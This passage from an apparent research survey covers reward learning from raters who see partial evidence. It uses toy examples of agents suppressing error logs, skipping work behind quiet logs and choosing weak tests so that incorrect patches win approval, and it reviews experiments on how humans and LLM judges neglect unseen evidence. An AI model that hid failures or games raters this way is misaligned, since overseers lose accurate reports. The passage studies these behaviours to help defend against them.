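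The same paper reports a simulation in which the assistant does have private information. A simulated person chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees one attribute of every product, the assistant sees the other attribute of some products, and both receive the value of the chosen product. The assistant can't speak, but it can hide products, and it does best to hide those that seem worst on the attribute it sees. Results were averaged over 30,000 trials for each setting, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100.

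When the assistant knew its attribute for two products and β was 0.01, it did best to hide four of the five, which in effect made the choice itself. With more reliable people it had to balance what hiding communicated against what it destroyed. The paper plots these results, and the averages at the two extremes follow from the rules of the game:

| Products hidden | Person who chooses at random | Person who always picks the best they can see |
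|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

For the reliable person, hiding a single product helps slightly, but the losses from hiding more soon outweigh the gains. In another set of trials, where the assistant had no private information, every additional hidden product lowered the average. Hiding products helped more when the assistant had more private information.

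### Persuading a rater who sometimes errs

Noise in a rater's choices changes an approval-seeking agent's reasons for choosing what the rater sees. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who always convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's method also works, though less well, on a receiver who makes Boltzmann-rational choices, which economists call a quantal-response receiver.

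In the earlier example, a coding agent writes correct patches 30% of the time and chooses which tests to run, and the rater knows its policy. If approving a correct patch is worth 1 to the rater, approving an incorrect one −1, and rejecting 0, then a rater who thinks a patch is correct with probability $\mu$ approves it with probability $\sigma(\beta(2\mu-1))$. Applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to this curve gives the tests that lead to the most approvals. Every correct patch passes these tests, and so do some incorrect ones.

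| β | Incorrect patches that pass | Rater's confidence after a pass | Approval rate | Approval rate with perfect tests | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks what seems better | 43% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 | 26% | 62% | 44% | 30% | 81% |
| 5 | 21% | 68% | 38% | 30% | 83% |
| 2 | 16% | 73% | 36% | 35% | 76% |

The perfectly reliable rater approves as soon as their confidence reaches 50%, so the agent supplies only enough evidence to reach that level. A noisy rater who is 50% confident approves only half the time, so the agent gains by supplying stronger evidence. At β = 5, the noisy rater gives more correct verdicts than the reliable one because the stronger evidence more than makes up for the noisy rater's mistakes. At β = 2, the mistakes cancel part of this gain, but the noisy rater is still correct more often.

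The agent benefits from weak tests here because its reward is the approval itself. Standard reward learning would convert approval rates back into log-odds, giving each patch a score of $\beta(2\mu-1)$. Because this score is linear in the rater's confidence, its average for a policy-aware rater is the same under any tests, so weak tests gain the agent nothing. Developers lose this protection if they reward the raw share of thumbs-up, or if their raters are so reliable that the program can't recover log-odds from the raters' choices.

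### Learning through a known belief

So far the learning program has modeled the rater as seeing everything. Lang and colleagues also ask what a program could learn if it were given the rater's belief after every log. The program would put that belief into the choice formula and search for a return function that explains the rater's choices. Their Theorem 5.2 describes how much of the return function would remain undetermined, even with unlimited comparisons.

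Write $\mathbf{B}$ for the operation that averages returns over the rater's belief after each log, and $\Gamma$ for the operation that adds up the rewards of the states in a history. If $G$ is the true return function, another return function $\tilde G$ fits the rater's choices equally well exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The condition on $G'$ has two parts. It must average to zero under the rater's belief after every log, so that the rater would never notice it, and it must be a sum of rewards for individual states. If only $G'=0$ meets both conditions, the choices determine the true return up to a constant, and a program that knows the belief can find the best policy. Otherwise some ambiguity remains.

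In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. Both are really worth 11, but the rater would make exactly the same choices if success with suppression were worth 111 and success with normal logging were worth −89, because the average is still 11. A program that inferred those values would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

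In the NumPy example the ambiguity disappears. A quiet log could come from an agent that installed NumPy successfully or from one that skipped it. Runs that leave unmistakable logs share states with the skipped run, and their scores show that skipping is worth 1. An optimistic rater, who gives a 90% probability to success, values the quiet log at 5.5. The program can then solve

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\,x=5.5$$

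to find that a quiet success is worth $x=6$.

Naive raters assign zero probability to hidden failures, so how much they would mind one has no effect on their choices. The theorem therefore implies that even a program with a perfect model of a naive rater can't learn this value. A rater with some suspicion reveals it through how far they mark down the silent log.

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever two histories always produce the same log, the belief alone can't distinguish all possible return functions. The program then has to use the fact that values are sums of state rewards, as it does in the NumPy example. Random noise in the logs can be easier to undo than clean deletion. If the logs are noisy versions of the full history, the noise satisfies a technical condition, and the rater is a Bayesian who rules nothing out in advance, then the choices determine the return function even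 when the program isn't given the log the rater saw.

When ambiguity remains, correcting for the rater's belief can produce a worse policy. In one of the paper's examples, some return functions fit all the choices but lead to policies worse than those that maximize apparent return.

### Small errors in the assumed belief

Nobody knows a rater's belief exactly. Theorem 5.4 shows that small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided that no ambiguity remains and the error is small enough. If the assumed belief is off by at most $\rho$, then

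$$\|\tilde G-G\|\le\rho\,\|G\|\,Q\Big(\big\|(r(\mathbf{B})^{T}r(\mathbf{B}))^{-1}\big\|,\ \|r(\mathbf{B})\|\Big).$$

Here $r(\mathbf{B})$ is $\mathbf{B}$ applied only to returns that are sums of state rewards, and $Q$ is a polynomial of degree 5. The inverse matrix is large when the rater would make nearly the same choices under two quite different return functions, and the bound is then too loose to be of much use.

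In the NumPy example, suppose the optimistic rater gives a quiet success a 90% probability and the program assumes 80%. The program then infers that a quiet success is worth 6.6, close to the true value of 6. Suppose instead that a pessimistic rater gives it 10% and the program assumes 20%. This rater values the quiet log at 1.5, so the program solves $0.8+0.2x=1.5$ and gets 3.5. Both assumptions are wrong by 10 percentage points, but the second leads the program to value a quiet success below a verbose one, which is worth 5. The agent would therefore go back to attaching the unwanted report. A pessimistic rater's choices contain little information about the value of success, so the program has to magnify that information, and any error with it.

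### A test on four toy problems

Lang and colleagues compared belief-aware learning with standard reward learning on two versions of the CUDA example and two of the NumPy example, all with $r=1$. The program received the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories and, in the belief-aware version, the synthetic rater's exact belief. Within each setting, all ten training runs gave the same policy. The true and apparent values below follow from the examples' rules.

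| Setting | Standard learning: policy | True value | Apparent value | Belief-aware learning: policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, even odds, 50% suspicion | suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| CUDA, one chance in ten, 90% suspicion | try with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | stop | 1 | −4.4 |
| NumPy, even odds, 90% optimism | skip | 1 | 5.5 | try quietly | 3 | 2.75 |
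| NumPy, even odds, 10% optimism | try with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | try quietly | 3 | 0.75 |

Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four settings, and standard learning found it in none. The theory explains both NumPy successes. Both CUDA settings are ambiguous, so the program could have learned a harmful return function in either. It did so in one, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other to luck.

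In each setting where belief-aware learning did better, the rater thought its policy was worse than standard learning's. When an attempt has a one in ten chance of success, stopping is the right choice, but the rater thinks it is almost 2 points worse than trying. A developer who compared the two methods by the raters' average scores would pick the wrong one whenever the methods differed. A developer using belief-aware learning has to trust a model of the raters over the raters' verdicts, and this experiment used a model that was correct by construction.

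### Beliefs about features

The history-based approach requires a probability for every possible sequence of states after every log. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, and assume that the value of a course of behaviour is a weighted sum of how strongly each feature is present:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda(\xi)_\omega\,R_\omega,\qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon(o)_\omega\,R_\omega.$$

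Here $\xi$ is what the agent did, $\lambda(\xi)_\omega$ is the strength of feature $\omega$ in it, and $R_\omega$ is how much the rater likes that feature. The rater's score for an observation $o$ uses the same weights $R_\omega$, but applies them to the strengths the rater believes are present, $\epsilon(o)_\omega$. Given these believed strengths, a program can infer the weights from the scores and then apply them to the actual strengths.

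The program can do this without ambiguity if the belief model is what Lang and Forré call complete. A sufficient condition is that every combination of features that can occur in the environment can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations the rater believes in across all the observations.

For example, suppose a rater cares about whether an answer is correct and, slightly, about its tone. They assume that confident answers are correct and hesitant ones are wrong. If they score a confident answer 7 points above a hesitant one, the program can't separate the value of correctness from the value of confidence. But suppose they also score a hesitant answer to an easy question, where they can see that the answer is right. If they score it 10 points above a hesitant wrong answer, correctness must be worth 10 and a confident tone −3. The program can then infer that a confident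 wrong answer is worth 3 points less than a hesitant wrong one, although the rater would score it 7 points higher and may never have knowingly seen one.

The rater doesn't have to judge the hard cases correctly, as long as other cases separate the features confused in the hard ones. Lang and Forré note that developers could choose observations for this purpose, including simulated situations or behaviour that people can evaluate.

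A weighted sum must still include the right features. In the CUDA example, a hidden failure has to be a feature of its own, because the user's extra dislike of it can't be split into a dislike of failures and a dislike of silence. Silence is harmless when nothing has failed. A naive rater never believes this feature is present, so its weight again can't be inferred from their choices.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement of an exact belief model because nobody has a complete list of the features people use. A model "covers" the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. They prove that a complete model that covers the true one can replace it. Coverage holds if a linear map turns the model's features into the rater's features and is consistent with the rater's beliefs about the observations.

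Because of this condition, Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Sparse autoencoders already map such representations linearly onto features people can interpret. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical, so it remains unknown whether any existing model's representations cover what human raters believe.

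### Is Boltzmann rationality an optimistic assumption?

Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as Boltzmann-rational ones do. This is clearly right in one respect, because constant, invertible noise is close to the best case for a learning program. A perfectly reliable rater's choices reveal less about the size of a gap, and a rater whose reliability depends on the log gives the agent another way to raise its score.

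Some of the evidence against Boltzmann rationality concerns people's beliefs rather than the choice formula. For example, the paper cites research on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Such an underestimate is a mistaken belief, and the theory already allows for any belief.

The paper also cites work on risk-sensitive choice, and a risk-averse rater could be harder to exploit than a Boltzmann-rational one. Suppose a rater judges each log by the worst thing that could have produced it. With $r=1$, this rater values a silent CUDA log at −5 and a logged failure at −4, so training favours honest logging even if the rater thinks a hidden failure is very unlikely. The rater also values a quiet NumPy log at only 1 point, so an agent can no longer get credit for work it skipped. The agent instead does the work and attaches the verbose report, which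 leaves the user with 2.5 points rather than the 1 point that results from 90% optimism.

This takes an extreme dislike of risk. If the fixed-prior rater from the ten-agent example mixes the average and the worst case, honest logging wins only once the worst case gets 79% of the weight. So the claim that real raters will do at least as badly is a reasonable expectation for mildly cautious people, but it fails for some raters.

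The word "optimistic" is less reassuring for belief-aware learning, which depends on the choice formula being true. Theorem 5.4 allows for errors in the assumed belief but not in the assumed noise. For example, the pessimistic NumPy rater gives a quiet success a 10% probability and values the quiet log 1.5 points above a visible failure. If raters are half as reliable as the program assumes when a log shows them so little, the program estimates a gap of 0.75 instead. Solving $0.9+0.1x=0.75$ for the value of a quiet success then gives $x=-1.5$. This estimate implies that the user would rather see the installation fail than succeed quietly, even though the program has the rater's belief exactly right.

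## Experiments on how people update from selected evidence

The theory so far has assumed a level of suspicion for each rater. Laboratory experiments can measure how people form beliefs, at least for simple questions whose correct answers the experimenter knows. These experiments suggest that people give too little thought to evidence they haven't seen. Other common errors in updating can make a rater too trusting or too suspicious.

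### Measuring how far people update

In a classic experiment, a participant knows how many red and blue balls each of two bags contains, and the odds that the experimenter will use each bag. The experimenter draws a ball from one of them, and the participant estimates how likely it is that the ball came from the first bag. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the ball are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that colour is from the first bag than from the second. Researchers take logarithms and fit two weights to people's answers:

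$$\ln(\text{posterior odds})=c\,\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})+d\,\ln(\text{prior odds}).$$

A Bayesian has $c=d=1$. A person with $c<1$ updates too little on new evidence, which psychologists call conservatism. A person with $d<1$ gives too little weight to their prior beliefs, which is called base-rate neglect.

For example, the fixed-prior rater in the ten-agent example puts the odds that there is a hidden failure behind a silent CUDA log at 1 to 4. Suppose the rater then learns that the run took several minutes, and that runs that long are nine times as common after a hidden failure as after a simple stop.

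| Rater | $c$ | $d$ | Suspicion of a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Conservative | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Ignores the prior odds | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

When the user's extra dislike of a hidden failure is $r=1$, training favours honest logging only if suspicion exceeds 5/6. Of these three raters, only the one who ignores the prior odds exceeds that threshold, because those odds favoured the harmless explanation.

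Base-rate neglect has the opposite effect when the rater has good reason for suspicion. Suppose developers tell a rater that ten agents with silent logs have hidden a failure for every one that stopped. The log doesn't favour either explanation, so a Bayesian's suspicion is 10/11 (about 0.91), which is enough to favour honest logging. A rater with $d=0.5$ reaches only 0.76. Telling raters what the agent has learned to do may therefore achieve less than the theory of policy-aware raters implies.

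Benjamin's 2019 survey of errors in probabilistic reasoning finds that both weights are typically below 1. Neither error consistently makes raters too trusting or too suspicious. Conservatism, for example, weakens the effect of both a suspicious clue and proof that the agent did its job.

### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, a pattern that a single value of $c$ cannot show. The switch occurs at evidence that would move a Bayesian from even odds to 64% confidence.

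Their estimates fit a curve on which evidence with a log likelihood ratio of $S$ has the effect of $0.88\,S^{0.76}$. The table applies this curve to a person who starts from even odds.

| Bayesian's confidence | Person's confidence | Implied weight $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56% | 1.29 |
| 60% | 61% | 1.09 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 99% | 94% | 0.61 |

In percentage points, the overreaction to a single weak signal is tiny. The underreaction to strong evidence is larger, leaving the person with 6% doubt where a Bayesian would have 1%.

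The pattern implies that raters are not suspicious enough of weak reassurance and too suspicious of strong reassurance, which slightly changes how much a persuasive agent can gain. The coding agent whose patches are correct 30% of the time could win approval for 60% of them from a Bayesian rater who approves at 50% confidence. If the rater instead follows the fitted curve, the agent needs slightly stronger tests, and the highest approval rate falls to 57%. For an agent whose patches are correct 45% of the time, a weak test is enough, and the rater overreacts to it, so the highest approval rate rises from 90% to 93%.

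Augenblick and colleagues also let people buy evidence. Participants bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have maximized their earnings. They particularly undervalued seeing several strong signals. If raters behave similarly when they choose what to inspect, they will glance at many summaries and open too few full logs. Developers who want occasional full checks, as Lang and colleagues suggest, may therefore need to schedule them.

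People with lower scores on a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, showed stronger versions of both biases. A pool of raters could therefore include people who want the same things from the agent but update by different amounts after seeing the same log.

### Silence in a disclosure game

In these tasks, nobody has chosen the evidence to influence the person reading it, but in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders with private information could decide whether to disclose it to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, so silence hurt senders less than the theory of unravelling predicts.

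The experiment also asked people for their beliefs, and receivers' actions closely followed the beliefs they stated. Their mistake therefore came at least partly from how they interpreted silence, and not only from noisy choices. In terms of the rater models, $p_H$ was too low.

Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

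Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism in receivers who had no repeated feedback. Feedback is easy to interpret in such a game, because a credulous receiver's mistakes about silent senders tend to be in the same direction. Suppose a sender's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5. Senders with 3 or more will disclose, so only 1s and 2s stay silent. A receiver who learns the truth after each guess finds that every guess about a silent sender was too high.

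For raters of AI systems, the closest equivalent would be showing them the complete record after they have judged a partial log. This experiment suggests that without seeing the complete record, raters would not be suspicious enough.

### Averaging what is on the screen

People can fail to correct for filtered evidence even when they know exactly how it was filtered. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this with a task that has no deceptive sender and needs only simple arithmetic. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants in a University of Bonn laboratory estimated their average.

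Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more numbers, chosen to agree with that guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number above 100, adding lower ones only when necessary to reach three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before starting.

In one task, the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw 150 and guessed "above" would then see 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the average was 110. Someone who forgot about the missing numbers would average the four visible ones and answer 130.

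In the Selected group, 74 people faced this problem, and their median answer was 120. The 38 people in the Control group saw the same numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing low number, so they had the same information. Their median answer was 110. Participants could therefore do the arithmetic when they saw all the numbers.

Enke summarised the errors with a weight $\chi$ like the one in de Clippel and Zhang's rule, where 0 means the Bayesian estimate and 1 means the plain average of the visible numbers. The average $\chi$ in the Selected group was 0.49, about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than in the Control group, depending on the statistical method. Because of the mistake, people in the Selected group could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates, compared with €10.32 in the Control group.

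The direction of the error depends on which evidence is missing. Participants who first guessed "above" tended to end up with estimates that were too high, and those who first guessed "below" with estimates that were too low. Similarly, a rater who reads a log that leaves out failures would not be suspicious enough, while a rater who starts with a low opinion of an agent and then sees mostly its failures would be too suspicious.

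Participants also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Across the Selected group and two variants of it, Enke classified 60% of participants as either Bayesian or fully neglectful, based on the rule that matched most of their answers. Only about half followed a stable rule, but 87% of those who did were exactly Bayesian or fully neglectful. Hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction. The less consistent participants still neglected the missing numbers, with an average $\chi$ of 0.35.

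This split matters when developers pool ratings. Of the 224 people in the three groups, 51 (about 23%) were almost exactly full-neglect types. Suppose the same share of a rater pool was naive and the rest were policy-aware. With $r=1$, training would favor hiding CUDA errors if developers averaged the scores, because 23% is above the 17% threshold, but not if they collected pairwise comparisons at β = 1, where the threshold is 32%. Some of the other participants were inconsistent, so treating them all as policy-aware is too generous, and a real pool with these habits would be easier to exploit.

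### Why people forget what they can't see

Enke ran further treatments, most with about 75 people each, to test whether participants noticed that numbers were missing but failed to work out the correction, or never thought of the missing numbers at all.

One treatment removed the filtering. The computer drew eight numbers and showed four at random. The best guess for each hidden number was 100, so if the visible numbers averaged 120, the best estimate of the average of all eight was 110. A large share of people again averaged only the visible numbers, and the distribution of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from the one in the Selected group. Since these participants had no selection effect to work out, they seem to have ignored the unseen numbers.

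A rater could make this mistake even with an honest agent. If a developer shows ten randomly chosen lines of a long log and all ten look good, the rater may judge the whole run by those lines and ignore prior knowledge of similar runs. If the ten lines look bad, the rater will be too harsh for the same reason.

Enke then made the visible numbers harder to process while leaving the correction equally easy. In the simple version, every number was either 70 or 130. In the complex version, the low numbers were still all 70, but the high ones took six different values between 104 and 150. A participant who had guessed "above" might see four 130s in the simple version and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the complex one, but every missing number was a 70 in both.

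Neglect was 0.25 to 0.29 higher on the $\chi$ scale in the complex version than in the simple version, where the median $\chi$ was 0 and the average 0.13. Reducing the draws from six to two, while keeping the complex values, also lowered neglect. People spent longer on the complex problems but still did worse. Enke's explanation is that processing the visible numbers distracted them from the missing ones.

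The theory of Boltzmann-rational raters implies that hard-to-read failures can score too well, because they make raters' choices noisier. Enke's experiment suggests that a complicated log can also help an agent by changing what raters believe, because it keeps their attention on what the log contains. Developers can't assume that extra detail will make raters think about what is missing.

### A hint and feedback

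In another treatment, Enke added a hint to the instructions and the decision screen. It told participants to pay attention to the draws they couldn't see, but not how to correct for them. The median $\chi$ fell from 0.50 to 0.10, and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. Some people evidently needed only a reminder, while others still got the answer wrong.

The gap between the median and the average would matter in training. Suppose raters had these values of $\chi$, the weight on taking the log at face value, when reading silent CUDA logs. With $r=1$, raters reward hiding errors if $\chi$ is above 1/6. If developers average the scores, the result depends on the average $\chi$, and 0.30 is still too high. If very reliable raters make pairwise choices instead, the majority determines the result, and a median of 0.10 is low enough for honest logging to win. Reading a log isn't the same as averaging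 numbers, so these figures only illustrate how the same reminder could work with pairwise choices and fail with averaged scores.

Feedback helped less than the hint did. Participants in the feedback treatment first did six similar tasks, and after each pair they learned the true averages and what their answers would have earned. In the next eight tasks, they showed no less neglect than people who had received no feedback.

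This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding, which applied to receivers without repeated feedback. Six tasks may be too few for people to learn. The error is also harder to learn from in Enke's task, because its direction depends on the first guess, and even a perfect reasoner's estimate usually misses the true average by a few points. A receiver in a disclosure game can learn the rule "silence is worse than I thought" without understanding selection. A rater who only sees that some past verdicts were wrong may not learn such a useful rule.

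Seeing other people's answers didn't help much either. In an earlier version of the study, participants gave an estimate, then saw the estimates of two others who had received the same selected information. They could then revise their own estimates, but mostly didn't. Asking raters to compare verdicts on the same incomplete log might therefore not correct their errors.

### Learning from other people's successes

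A rater's expectations about agents come partly from past cases, and someone may have filtered those too. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) used an investment game in which people could learn from the outcomes of others' investments. People neglected the selection in those outcomes, and this bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated and milder when different people's information was more correlated.

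An example shows how both effects can arise. Suppose half of all projects would succeed, and an investor's own signal about a project is right 60% of the time. A project with a good signal then has a 60% chance of success. The investor looks up past projects that also gave them a good signal, but can see outcomes only for those that someone else chose to fund.

| Who chose the past projects | Success rate the investor sees | Correct chance of success |
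|---|---|---|
| Someone relying on the same signal | 60% | 60% |
| Someone with a separate signal, right 60% of the time | 69% | 60% |
| Someone with a separate signal, right 90% of the time | 93% | 60% |

Skilled investors avoid most failures, so the record of projects they funded is the most misleading guide to a new project. If everyone relies on the same signal, the funded projects are the right comparison for a new investor.

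Raters who base their expectations of an agent on its published successes could make the same mistake. The better the agent or its developer is at spotting and omitting failures, the more impressive the remaining examples are. These raters would again not be suspicious enough, this time because of their prior rather than the log they are judging.

### Beliefs about what an AI system can do

Raters' beliefs about what an agent can do also affect which behaviour they want it to learn. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly would choose the cliff road, but one who expects it to make mistakes would choose the longer road, even if a video showed a car reaching its destination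 safely along the cliff.

In their model, the rater judges each action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average from the same position. The advantage depends on what the agent does next, so the rater has to imagine a policy, $\pi_{\text{belief}}$. The probability of preferring one clip to another is then

$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}-\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}\Big]\Big),$$

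where $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are the clips, the $\sigma$ outside the brackets is the S-shaped curve used earlier, $\alpha$ plays the role of the inverse temperature, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps.

Suppose the cliff road is worth 5 if the car drives well and −5 if it makes a mistake, while the safe road is worth 0. At $\alpha=1$, a rater who puts the chance of a mistake at 10% prefers the cliff road 98% of the time, while a rater who puts it at 70% prefers the cliff road only 12% of the time. Both have seen the same clips and know exactly what happened in them. If we fitted a reward model without accounting for their expectations, we would mistake the second rater's caution for a dislike of the cliff road itself.

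Dandekar and colleagues define the rater's ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy that training can achieve with the available comparisons. If the agent can learn to act perfectly and has unlimited, noise-free comparisons, the rater should assume perfect behaviour. If the agent will always make some mistakes, the rater should allow for them.

They prove a limit on the loss in a simple setting with noiseless choices, one-step clips and an agent that can learn a separate action for each state. If the rater misjudges one action by $\delta$ relative to the ideal belief, the resulting policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.5 can lead to a loss of up to 5 points. A corollary for several errors uses only the largest one, which seems too optimistic because errors about two actions in the same state can add up. For example, a rater who underrates the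 better action by 0.55 and overrates the worse one by 0.55 can reverse a true gap of 1.

In a simulation, an agent had to cross a small grid with cliffs. It took random steps with a probability that was fixed in each setting. Simulated raters assumed a value for this probability, which could be wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

| Rater assumes | Agent makes no random steps | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
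|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random steps | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random steps, where raters did better by assuming none. A belief closer to the truth wasn't always better either: when half the agent's steps could be random, assuming 10% was worse than assuming none. Too little trust was the worse mistake in this grid. Assuming that a flawless agent took random steps worsened the result by at least 4.4 points, while assuming that the most erratic agent took none worsened it by only 1.1.

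### Changing raters' expectations with a video

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether human raters' preferences depend on their expectations. They made videos with a driving simulator and divided participants at random into three groups. One group first watched a car drive safely and overtake a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third group watched neither video.

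All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same path, but in one the car drove faster, so a mistake could lead to an accident. Participants read that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, which was meant to make them think about what the car might learn.

The experiment began with 259 people. After attention checks and random removals to equalise the groups, 46 remained in each. Those who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched the safe drive ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving about two times in three, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

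The result gives qualified support to the claim that expectations affect preferences. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and the videos could have affected confidence as well as preferences. Watching a crash might also make people more worried about accidents in general, whatever they think of this car. To check what the videos had changed, the researchers asked which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the written replies for safety. Replies from the group that had watched the crash received lower ratings. This is evidence that the group's beliefs about the car had changed, but general worry about accidents might have led to similar replies.

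A video of good driving makes people more willing to reward risky behaviour, and a video of bad driving makes them less willing, so selected evidence can lower or raise suspicion. This finding doesn't show whether people start out trusting or suspicious, or whether they would be right to.

Doubting an agent's ability is also different from suspecting it of hiding something. If the fixed-prior rater in the ten-agent example came to expect every installation attempt to fail, instead of half of them, the rater's suspicion of a silent log would rise only from 1/5 to 1/3, far below the 5/6 needed for honest logging. A video of failed installations would therefore protect training less than a video of an agent deleting its error messages.

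Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's limitations, or regularly showing them how the current version behaves. They warn that the examples must be representative, because examples that leave out failures could mislead raters. Enke's results suggest that many people wouldn't notice the missing failures unless something reminded them to look.

### From paid participants to trained annotators

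Laboratory participants have some advantages over raters. Enke told people exactly how the computer chose what to show, tested their understanding and paid them for accuracy. A rater reading an agent's log usually has to work out alone that something could be missing, and nobody can give them exact odds. If people neglect unseen evidence even when they know the selection rule, they should neglect it more when they don't. Real logs are also more complicated than four numbers, which should increase the neglect further.

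Experience, however, could help annotators account for missing evidence. A programmer who knows `2>/dev/null` may notice that a command could have discarded its errors, while a student looking at a set of numbers has no similar experience to draw on. Developers can also put a reminder about missing evidence in every annotator's instructions and choose annotators who do well on such tasks. In Enke's data, people with better school grades neglected missing evidence less. So did people who took longer, though this relationship was weak. If it is taken at face value, a fully neglectful participant would need about four extra minutes per task to reach the Bayesian answer, and participants spent 48 seconds on average.

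Repeatedly telling annotators in training that agents hide failures could also make them distrust every silent log, including those of agents that rightly stopped, and so cause the overjustification seen in the CUDA example. Enke's hint had a clear correct answer, and the draws it pointed to really were missing, but annotators warned about hidden failures will sometimes see logs where nothing is hidden.

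Developers could measure their own annotators' suspicion by showing them silent logs and asking how likely each log is to hide a failure. The answers would estimate $p_H$ for the people whose verdicts train the system. Developers would also need the full records for those logs to check whether $p_H$ was too high or too low. Repeating the exercise with logs from later in training would show whether annotators' beliefs kept up with changes in the agent's behavior.

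## Experiments on how LLM judges update

Developers can examine an LLM judge more closely than they can a human annotator, because they can put the same question to it thousands of times, ask it for a probability, or read the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. Researchers have used these methods to compare how language models update with Bayes' rule. Recent models do very well on textbook problems, but several models from 2024 and 2025 learned little from evidence when the task didn't look like a probability problem. Most of the experiments use evidence that nobody has selected, so they test only part of what a rater needs.

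### Comparing a model's updates with Bayes' rule

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses next-word probabilities to measure how models update. In one example, a conversation about literature leads up to the words "My favourite author is", and the model gives probabilities to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The researchers then add a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and measure how far the log-odds between the two authors move. To find the change that Bayes' rule requires, they have the speaker name Austen or Shakespeare first, then measure how much more probability the model gives the remark after one name than after the other.

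Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the actual and the required moves over 6,460 comparisons. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Every model updated too little. Among the models the paper lists figures for, the actual move averaged only 30% to 48% of the required one. At 48%, evidence that should take a rater from even odds to 90% confidence would take it only to 74%. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to people gives 83%, though for a very different task.

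Imran and colleagues don't know why the models under-updated, but suspect it has to do with how improbable the evidence sentences were. They tested only base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so the figure may not apply to the models developers use as judges.

A high coefficient also doesn't rule out a naive rater. The test takes the likelihoods from the model itself, so it checks whether the model's beliefs are consistent, not whether they are right. A judge that expected every failed installation to leave an error message could update perfectly on a log without one and conclude that nothing had failed.

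Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave several versions of ChatGPT a ball-drawing task of the kind psychologists give to people. They measured each participant's efficiency, the chance of choosing correctly divided by the chance that a perfect Bayesian would. People scored above 96%. GPT-3.5 scored 12.1% below people on the basic task and 21.9% below on a harder version that asked for a probability. GPT-4 did about as well as people, GPT-4o beat them by 1% and 3.5% respectively, and o1 came close to 100% in a limited test.

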